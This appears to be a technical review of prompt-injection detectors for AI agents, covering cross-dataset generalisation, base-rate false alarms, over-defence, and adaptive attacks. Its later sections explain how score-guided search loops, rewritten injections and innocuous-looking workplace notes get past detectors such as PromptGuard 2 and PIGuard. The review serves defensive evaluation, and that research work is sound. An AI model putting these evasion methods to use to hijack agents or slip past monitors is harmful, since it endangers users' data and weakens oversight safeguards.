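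A detector that can tell an attacked page from its paired control may still not be responding to the instruction's meaning. A language model rewrote the text around each injection but left the injection's wording unchanged, so a detector could learn to look for a change in style. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. The change in style comes from how the team built the collection and would be absent from a live website. The language mismatch does occur on real websites, but it's useful only as long as attackers don't write in the language of the page. Pairing can't remove either cue, because both are part of the difference between the attacked page and its control.

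### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much a detector gains from training on other texts from the same source. He combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a password, as well as prompt injections.

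The detectors in this study are probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Fomin ran each text through a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message (4,096 numbers for this model), and trained a logistic regression to separate malicious from harmless texts. Three of the four main models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Training the probes did not change the language model, so these results may not carry over exactly to detectors like BrowseSafe-Guard, whose training also adjusts the language model.

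In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the texts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher removes one dataset completely, trains on the others, and tests on the one removed:

result for dataset *i* = score on D<sub>i</sub> of a classifier trained on every dataset except D<sub>i</sub>.

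The researcher repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did so 17 times, having merged two datasets that used the same password game.

| Language model behind the probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the share of cases in which a harmless text outscored a malicious one rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. For the smallest model, it rose from 0.2% to 17.1%.

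The effect of leaving a dataset out of training varied widely between datasets, which an average would hide. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless office emails in the Enron dataset when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of an agent's tools, was left out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its injections and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

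Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling scores across classifiers. Fomin trained a separate classifier to score each left-out dataset, then pooled all the scores before computing the AUROC. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each one ranks its own texts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But pooling can't explain the whole fall, because the AUROC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655.

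Another objection is that the datasets use different definitions of "malicious". A probe that has learned one definition will do badly on a dataset that uses another, which isn't quite the same as failing to recognise a new attack. I think this objection is somewhat persuasive for harmful requests but much less so for the Enron emails, which nobody would call attacks.

### Dataset shortcuts

After merging, 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that identifies one of those datasets also reveals the label. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset picked the right one of 18 in 96.6% of cases, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

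To see whether the probes relied on such cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin checked how well each weight survived when a dataset was missing:

retention of a feature = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets).

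If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but only 0.06 when a particular dataset is left out, its retention is 3%, which means its weight came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

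Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were about equally active on malicious and harmless texts. The other six were clearly more active on malicious texts, so they would have looked like good attack features to anyone who checked only that difference in activity.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the fall in AUROC. Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the Llama activations that best identify a dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tested raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

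Among the small detectors with high scores, PromptShield came closest to this kind of test, since its test texts came from datasets not in its training data. WebAgentGuard's scores fell on outside tests, which fits the same pattern. There is no comparable result for BrowseSafe-Guard.

### Existing guards on indirect injections

Fomin also ran three ready-made guards on the collection. On indirect injections in emails, code and tables, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, caught 7.1%. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 can't represent the tool definitions in InjecAgent, so Fomin tested only the judge on those attacks, and it caught 21.5%.

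These numbers are low partly because the guards were designed for a different task. Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content, and it caught 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests. The judge's result depended mostly on its prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%, but the prompt with the highest recall also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. Adding three examples to the prompt gave a more usable result, with 46.0% recall at a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

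Fomin's own probe caught 66.7% of the indirect injections when their dataset was left out of training, at an FPR of 6.8%. PromptGuard 2 had an FPR of only 0.4%, and tightening the probe's threshold to match that rate cut its recall to 20.5%. At equal FPR, PromptGuard 2 did better on indirect injections, although the paper's introduction credits the probe with a lead.

### One detector, many scores

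PromptGuard 2 has been tested independently more often than any of the detectors with near-perfect scores, and its measured performance ranges from excellent to useless. The version discussed here has 86 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the smallest detector in the 0.8-to-8-billion range. Its results are evidence about encoder classifiers, but the reasons they disagree apply to detectors of any size.

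| Test | Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English jailbreaks, Meta's private benchmark | set for 1% FPR | 97.5% | 1% |
| Password extraction, public datasets | one fixed setting | 100% | 0.4% |
| Indirect injections, public datasets | one fixed setting | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Conditional injections in documents | default, 0.5 | 16.5% | – |
| Conditional injections in documents | set for 1% FPR | 52.7% | 1% |
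| Conditional injections in agent traffic | set for 1% FPR | 17.6% | ≈1% |
| Harmless agent tasks (AgentHarm) | not given | – | 96% |
| Harmless chat messages (ToxicChat) | not given | – | 98% |

Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports the highest recall at a 1% FPR. Meta built the benchmark from datasets that it had not used for training, so familiarity with the sources doesn't fully explain the score. The card gives an AUROC of 0.998, whereas Meta's LlamaFirewall paper gives 0.98 with the same recall. If the card is right, the AUROC did not fall from the first PromptGuard to the second.

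*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports the lower scores on conditional injections, which take effect only when some later event occurs. The team tested PromptGuard 2 on 1,870 of these injections and 3,998 harmless documents. It caught 16.5% of the injections at the default threshold and 52.7% at a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUROC was 0.954, so it ranked most of the injections above most of the harmless documents, but it gave most of the injections scores below 0.5.

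Meta's 97.5% is 81 points higher than this 16.5%. About 36 of those points come from the threshold, since the same detector scored 16.5% and 52.7% on the same texts at different thresholds. The other 45 points remain when both tests allow 1% false alarms, so they must come from the difference in texts.

This is partly a matter of definition. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and Meta dropped the first version's "injection" label because it found the label too broad to be useful. By design, then, the classifier lets through an indirect injection that merely adds a request. The plainly harmful requests in Fomin's collection also fall outside this definition, and it caught 36.7% of them.

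Training data also explains some of the high scores. When Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PromptGuard 2 on conditional injections, its recall at 1% FPR rose from 52.7% to 87.8%. The same generator produced the training and test injections, so this score was also measured on injections similar to the training data. The team removed 131 test examples whose payload also occurred in the training data. They couldn't do this for ordinary, unconditional injections because every payload in that part of the test also occurred in the training data, 68.2% of them word for word. They didn't publish the retrained detectors' recall on ordinary injections because it would have measured memorization.

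The format of the text also matters. Szczepaniak and colleagues ran the detectors on the tool outputs that an agent received in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. The documents in the first test were around 300 characters long, while the tool outputs were structured data with a median length of 597 characters. PromptGuard 2's recall fell from 52.7% on the documents to 17.6% on the tool outputs, while the recall of PIShield, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 13.4% to 56.6%. Anyone who chose between the two using only the document results would have picked the one with lower recall on the agent's tool outputs.

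Meta also used AgentDojo, and according to the model card, PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks at a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. But in the test with conditional injections, it lowered the attack success rate by about a third, from 34.3% to 22.7%. The two tests used different agents, thresholds and attacks, and PromptGuard 2's original training did not include conditional injections.

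The test data can also inflate a detector's score. In the password-extraction part of Fomin's collection, every text begins with the same system prompt, an instruction to guard a password whatever instructions the user gives. Fomin passed the whole conversation to PromptGuard 2 as plain text, so the perfect recall may be partly due to this shared opening. The attacks themselves are probably easy to recognise too. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists a recall of 97.3% on Gandalf, a related set of password attacks, but an F1 of only 23.5% on another small public set, from the company Deepset.

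The two very high FPRs are harder to explain. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that PromptGuard 2 flagged 96% of the 208 harmless agent tasks in AgentHarm and 98% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Fomin measured 0.4% on about 41,000 harmless texts, most of them ordinary prompts and instructions. Mozilla.ai lists 3.2% on NotInject, a set of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks and should therefore provoke false alarms.

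A different threshold could explain the 98% FPR only if it were so low that the detector flagged nearly everything, and Addagada gives no threshold for these figures. Differences between the texts probably don't explain it, since ordinary chat messages resemble the prompts on which Fomin found almost no false alarms. Misreading the detector's labels would produce numbers like these. Addagada describes a similar error in an earlier evaluation of Semalith, where the code counted harmless financial questions as harmful, but we have no direct evidence of one here. The 96% and 98% figures can't be reconciled with the other measurements, and without a rerun that reports the threshold and label mapping, they are weak evidence that PromptGuard 2 flags harmless text.

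## What does a near-perfect score mean in real traffic?

Half of the pages in BrowseSafe-Guard's test contain an injection, but on the open web almost none do. That makes each alarm much less trustworthy. Statisticians call the share of inputs that really are injections the base rate, and precision depends on it:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

When injections are rare, harmless pages outnumber them so heavily that even a low false-positive rate (FPR) produces more false alarms than catches.

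### Alarms per million pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Removing tutorials and news articles that only quoted such phrases left 12,075 injections, or about 10 per million URLs. Because some pages contain several injections, about 8 pages per million are affected.

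Suppose BrowseSafe-Guard screened a million pages as HTML and ten of them contained injections. At about 97.95% recall and a 1.35% FPR, it would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 13,500 harmless pages, so about one alarm in 1,400 would be real. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Per million pages | Half attacked, as in the test | 1 in 1,000 attacked | 1 in 100,000 attacked |
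|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injections caught | 489,750 | 980 | about 10 |
| Injections missed | 10,250 | 20 | 0 or 1 |
| False alarms | 6,750 | 13,490 | 13,500 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 6.8% | 0.07% |

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of pages an agent reads during a task. If false alarms are independent across pages, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages has a 49% chance of at least one. BrowseSafe-Guard's stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.83%, lowers that chance to 34%.

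If 1 page in 100,000 contains an injection, the FPR would have to be about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real. The BrowseSafe++ test couldn't show that a detector was this good, because it has only 9,175 harmless pages and a single false alarm would mean an FPR of 0.011%.

### How often does an agent meet an injection?

An agent's own traffic may contain many more injections than the scan suggests. Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound, because a phrase search misses injections that are obfuscated, in other languages or inside images. Common Crawl also has little content from behind logins, and it misses any injection that a website shows only to AI agents. Attackers can also email an injection directly to a particular company's assistant instead of waiting for it to come across a web page.

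Other findings from the scan suggest the opposite. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so a detector that reads only HTML would miss them. All the injections came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and they were rarer on the most popular websites.

Many of the injections had purposes other than attacking a user, such as telling AI scrapers to leave the content alone or trying to make bots reveal themselves. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which includes results from two other search services, only 13 tried to extract private data.

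Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Damianakis and Psounis. But even a much larger increase would leave most alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the scan, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 14 false alarms for every injection it caught.

The data behind BrowseSafe++ suggest that a deployed filter had a similar problem. A later vote confirmed at most about 11% of the distinct pages that the agent's language-model classifier flagged. This upper limit assumes that every confirmed page came from the classifier. The classifier's true precision may have been higher than 11%, since Chen and colleagues probably discarded some real injections.

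### What a stricter threshold costs

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Jacob and colleagues published PromptShield's recall at four false-positive rates, so we can work out what a developer would gain and lose by raising it. The table assumes a million texts, 1,000 of them injections.

| FPR | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
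| 1% | 948 | 52 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 122 | 4,995 | 15.0% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 347 | 999 | 39.5% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 525 | 500 | 48.7% |

Going from the loosest setting to the strictest removes 95% of the false alarms, but the detector then misses ten times as many injections. Even at the strictest setting, about half of the alarms are false.

Even a few missed injections matter, because a detector gives the same text the same score every time. An attacker who finds one wording that passes can send it to everyone who uses that detector at the same threshold, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to find only one. Raising the threshold lets more wordings through and brings others closer to passing. An injection that scores 0.95 is far above a threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.94 a small change in wording may get it through.

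PromptShield also achieved its 47.5% recall at the strictest setting against fairly easy attacks. The test used fixed templates that nobody had adjusted to evade the detector, and Jacob and colleagues left out computer-optimised attacks because they take a lot of computation to produce.

### PIDS-Bench: harmless text that resembles an attack

The calculations so far assume that a detector's FPR is the same in real traffic as on the test. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim checked this assumption with seven detectors. They trained three themselves: a simple word-frequency model and two encoder classifiers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four were ready-made: ProtectAI's detector, another encoder called DeBERTa-PI, PromptGuard 2, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Only Llama Guard 3 has more than 0.8 billion parameters, and it is a general safety model, so the results are mainly evidence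 about encoder classifiers.

Besides an ordinary test of 3,918 texts, the benchmark has five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble injections
- 405 obfuscated injections
- 2,297 texts with a more even mix of attack types
- 2,000 texts about medicine, law, finance and code
- 1,998 texts in unusual formats, such as structured data

Shire and Kim took 872 of the harmless look-alikes from three public collections of prompts and conversations. They selected these by topic, such as security or system prompt design, not because a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 to be especially difficult.

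| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, public look-alikes | FPR, written look-alikes | Recall, obfuscated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies | 96.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.8% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI | 90.4% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 53.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% |
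| Llama Guard 3 | 56.9% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% |

DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test, but it flagged almost a third of the public look-alikes. Its false positive rate in real traffic would depend on how common such look-alikes are. If they made up 1% of a service's harmless inputs, the rate would rise from 1.2% to about 1.5%. At a security help desk where they made up half of the harmless inputs, it would be about 16%.

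Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public look-alikes. They trained three detectors five times each and tried thresholds from 0 to 1, but no threshold met both targets. Among thresholds that kept F1 high enough, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In the DeBERTa-v3 run they examined closely, 32.1% of all the look-alikes scored 0.9 or higher, so a slightly higher threshold would not have corrected these mistakes.

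Performance also varied by subject. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of injections in medical, legal and financial texts but only 43.5% in texts about code, where the word-frequency model caught 91.6%. On legal texts, both models caught nearly all injections but flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, although DistilBERT's false-positive rate varied widely between training runs.

Changing the format of harmless text caused even more false alarms. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts placed inside structured data and 91.8% of those given an official-looking opening. Shire and Kim made these prompts from the look-alikes, which were already difficult to classify, so the figures overstate the effect of format alone. The results are still worrying for classifiers used with agents, because agents' tools often return structured data.

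All three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had a recall above 96% on obfuscated injections, but the test used three kinds of character-level change that also occur in the training data. The result shows that detectors can learn to recognize kinds of obfuscation they were trained on, but it is little evidence that they can recognize new ones. The attacker in PIDS-Bench is also static. PromptGuard 2 caught only 36.9% of the injections in the ordinary test, so its low recall on obfuscated ones doesn't show that obfuscation defeated it.

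### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words or phrases common in attacks. A programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning may trigger an alarm because many injections contain the word "ignore".

Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test, described in *InjecGuard*, to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in collections of harmless texts and injections, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three human raters narrowed these down to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

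Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained their own detector, an encoder classifier based on DeBERTa-v3. It is now called PIGuard, after the published version of their paper, *PIGuard*. They first trained it on about 77,000 texts, mostly from public datasets, and then ran every token in its vocabulary through it one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of these tokens, and the team added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

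| Detector | FPR, NotInject | FPR, other harmless texts | Injections caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Trigger words can't fully explain the first PromptGuard's false alarms, since it also flagged most of the other harmless texts. Jacob and colleagues noticed that it classified even a simple greeting as an injection.

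A low FPR on NotInject doesn't show that a guard detects injections well. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 prompts, but it also missed more than 70% of the injections. The same caution applies to newer safety guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms on NotInject for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, while the FPR of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. These guards look for unsafe content in general, so some may pass NotInject only because they are not very sensitive to injections.

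### Does training on hard harmless examples help?

The added texts lowered PIGuard's FPR on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of injections it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Another method of reducing reliance on trigger words achieved a similar FPR, but the detector caught only 65.5% of injections with that method.

Part of PIGuard's improvement may come from training data that resembles the test. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject itself, but the same language model wrote both sets of texts, following the same instructions and using one to three suspicious words or tokens at a time.

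Outside tests were less favourable. Mozilla.ai compared ten detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found PIGuard the most consistent. It caught 96% of injections in emails and 94% in tables, but its precision of 79% on the email test implies that it flagged about a quarter of the 11,248 harmless prompts. PIGuard was also the earlier detector that caught only 20.4% of injections in PromptShield's comparison.

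Shire and Kim's experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of harmless text more clearly. They added 419 harmless look-alikes of their own to the training data and retrained both encoders. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written look-alikes, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's FPR fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written look-alikes and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the drop on the public ones varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts.

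The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples. Trigger words and the form of the prompt both contributed to the remaining false alarms. Before the extra training, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of public look-alikes that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained a detector on examples generated to fit particular contexts. This sharply reduced both missed attacks and false alarms on their own datasets, and they report that the improvement carried over to outside tests. Shire and Kim haven't tried training on harmless prompts from the same kind of source as their public look-alikes. A developer could do this with logs of real traffic, but someone would first have to check that the logged texts were harmless.

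## What happens when an attacker optimises against the detector?

All the tests so far used injections written in advance. A detector with high recall on these tests probably makes an attacker's job harder, but the tests don't measure how much harder when the attacker can rewrite a blocked text and try again.

### An average and a single exception

Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's score for a page that contains the attacker's text *x*, and let τ be the threshold. Recall on a static test of *n* injections is an average:

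recall = (number of injections with *s*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ τ) / *n*.

The attacker has one particular goal, such as getting an email assistant to forward a private message, and needs one text that meets two conditions:

*s*(*x*) < τ, and the target model carries out the goal when it reads *x*.

Two detectors with the same 98% recall can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can find an injection that evades them and still works on the agent. One might miss only garbled injections that no agent would obey. The other might miss every injection written as a polite note from a colleague, if such notes made up 2% of the test injections. An attacker could then use that style for almost any goal.

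Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. They study agents without a detector, so the constraint at the end of this version is an addition to their formula:

choose *x* to maximise P(*y*\* | C(*c*, *x*)), subject to *s*(*x*) < τ.

Here *c* is everything in the agent's input the attacker doesn't control, C inserts the attacker's text into it, and *y*\* is the output the attacker wants. The constraint can weaken an attack even when it doesn't stop it. If the detector catches the wording the agent is most likely to obey, the attacker has to use less persuasive wording.

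Nasr and colleagues argue that a test of a defence should use the strongest attacker available, with no artificial limit on computing power. They want to know whether an attacker can break the defence at all, and they don't count a few days of computing time as real protection. This standard is stricter than some developers need, since a defence that makes attacks harder may still be worth having. But a static test doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker can break the defence or how much harder the defence makes the attack.

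### Sixty-four attempts

BrowseSafe-Guard misses about 2.05% of attacked pages in HTML. Suppose an attacker makes 64 attempts, each with an independent 2.05% chance of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one gets past is

1 − (1 − 0.0205)<sup>64</sup> ≈ 73%.

The chance already exceeds one half after 34 attempts.

The attempts wouldn't be independent, though. The detector gives the same text the same score every time, so sending it 64 times is no better than sending it once. Slightly different wordings also tend to fail together, because they share most of what made the original suspicious. The 2.05% is also an average over very different injections. If the detector caught every possible wording of 97.95% of them and no wording of the rest, an attacker rewording one injection would still have a 2.05% chance, however many times they tried. So 73% is probably too high for an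 attacker who is only guessing.

An attacker can evade a detector in fewer tries if they can see its score. An injection made of ten phrases, each with two possible wordings, has 1,024 versions. If a detector passes only one of them, an attacker who learns only whether each version passed would need about 512 tries on average. An attacker who also saw a score that fell with every correct choice could change one phrase at a time, keep the changes that lowered the score, and finish within 11 tries. Real detectors are much less orderly, but an attacker who sees the score can still learn from failed attempts.

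### The search loop

Most adaptive attacks have the same structure, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the system, selects the most promising ones, and updates the method of proposing new candidates. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. It comes in four main forms:

| Form | Where new candidates come from | What the attacker needs |
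|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A calculation of which changes to the text should improve the score | The model's parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model that learns from the rewards its attempts earn | A result for each attempt |
| Search | Changes to the best earlier candidates, often made by a language model | A result for each attempt |
| Human | A person who looks at what happened and tries something else | Whatever the person can observe |

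Gradient attacks require the most access to the model, but they have not been the most effective attacks against language models. Text changes in whole tokens, and a small change can have a large, unpredictable effect. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient attack with a search led by a language model, on an agent built on Qwen3-4B with no detector. When looking for one injection to use across many tasks, the search had an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.2%, compared with 24.1% for the gradient attack, which had full access to the model. In a smaller test, replacing the gradient's suggestions with random ones worked about as well.

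Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore protect it less than one might expect. But gradients could be more useful for attacking a detector than for attacking an agent, because a detector produces a single score, while an attack on an agent has to bring about a whole action.

### Four detectors under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including four detectors: PromptGuard 2, ProtectAI's classifier, PIGuard, and Google's commercial filter Model Armor. They tested the detectors with 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

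The attack was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates at a time, based on a selection of earlier attempts. For each earlier attempt, it received the agent's output and a rating from another language model. It also received the detector's confidence score and decision, so it had more feedback than most real attackers would. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario. A scenario counted as a success if the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once, so the ASR in this study is a share of scenarios, not of attempts.

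The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
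| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a misleading static test. It stopped the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 71% of them. The other three detectors did poorly even against the fixed attack. PromptGuard 2, for example, lowered that attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%, so the static test had already exposed the weakness that the search confirmed with a 94% success rate.

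PIGuard partly resisted the attacks, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74.2% to 39.2%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would remain if PIGuard were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate (FPR).

The detectors slowed the search. The median number of queries rose from 13 to between 21 and 46, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. But 46 queries is still a small number for an automated attacker.

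The results also depended on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The success rate fell to 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor, but stayed at 75% with PromptGuard 2. It rose to 81% with ProtectAI's classifier, but this increase is probably an artefact, since results varied a lot between runs and the team left out some scenarios for that detector only.

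Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace notes and contained no open attempt to override the user. A detector that reads such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging many genuine ones. Harmless look-alikes create the same conflict between recall and false alarms, but here the attacker is searching for text on the boundary.

Nasr and colleagues also write that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks, although they give no separate figures for combinations. A second detector helps on a static test. If two detectors each missed 2% of injections independently, together they would miss only 0.04%. But an adaptive attacker needs only one effective text that gets past both, and detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same injections. Each added detector also produces its own false alarms.

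### Human attackers

The same team ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know whether a defence was in place, but they beat every challenge.

The search and the competition had 29 combinations of scenario, agent and defence in common. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the participants had many separate chances between them and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

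The competition is less useful for measuring how much a detector helps. The team ran one scenario on six agents with and without PromptGuard 2, and on five of them a larger share of attempts succeeded with the detector. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with it and 9.3% without. This is probably because the two versions attracted people of different skill, or because some people had practised on one version before trying the other. PromptGuard 2 is unlikely to have made the agents easier to hijack.

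### Do these results apply to larger detectors?

Three of the four detectors are encoder classifiers, and the size of Model Armor isn't public. The study is therefore not direct evidence about detectors with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters.

Larger detectors may hold up better against an attacker who optimises against them. In PromptShield's static test, the 8-billion-parameter model caught more than twice as many injections as an encoder trained on the same data. When a detector misses fewer injections, the attacker's search has fewer to find. Some larger detectors also receive more context. WebAgentGuard receives the user's request along with the page, so it could in principle flag an ordinary-looking instruction that is unrelated to that request.

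The search did not rely on anything specific to encoders. It needs only a way to rank attempts, which any detector with a visible score provides. A detector that outputs a verdict without a score gives the attacker less information, but the attacker may still learn whether each attempt passed. Nasr and colleagues also defeated DataSentinel, a detector built on a fine-tuned language model, so the problem isn't limited to encoders.

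These arguments aren't conclusive without a test on a detector in this size range. Chen and colleagues ran one on their own 0.8-billion-parameter detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, after attacking agents that had no detector.

### BrowseSafe-Adapt: attacks on unprotected agents

BrowseSafe-Adapt starts with an injection from the BrowseSafe++ collection and inserts it into a page in a sandbox, a closed test environment with simulated files and messages. The agent then carries out the user's task. If the attack fails, an automatic check identifies which parts of the attacker's goal are unmet, one language model reviews the agent's actions to work out why, and another rewrites the injection. The sandbox returns to its starting state before every attempt.

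The rewriting model can change the wording, format and position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. To avoid repeated variations on one idea, the system keeps an archive of different approaches and periodically restarts from the original injection and the best candidates so far.

Chen and colleagues ran this process on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks each and at most 64 attempts per task. For comparison, the middle column below shows the calculated success rate if 64 attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success as the first.

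| Agent, no detector | ASR, original injection | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | ASR, up to 64 attempts with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
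| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The static test did not even predict which agents would be most robust to adaptive attack. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked equally safe on the original injections, and both looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5. After the attacker adapted the injections, Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant of the seven agents and Kimi K2 the least.

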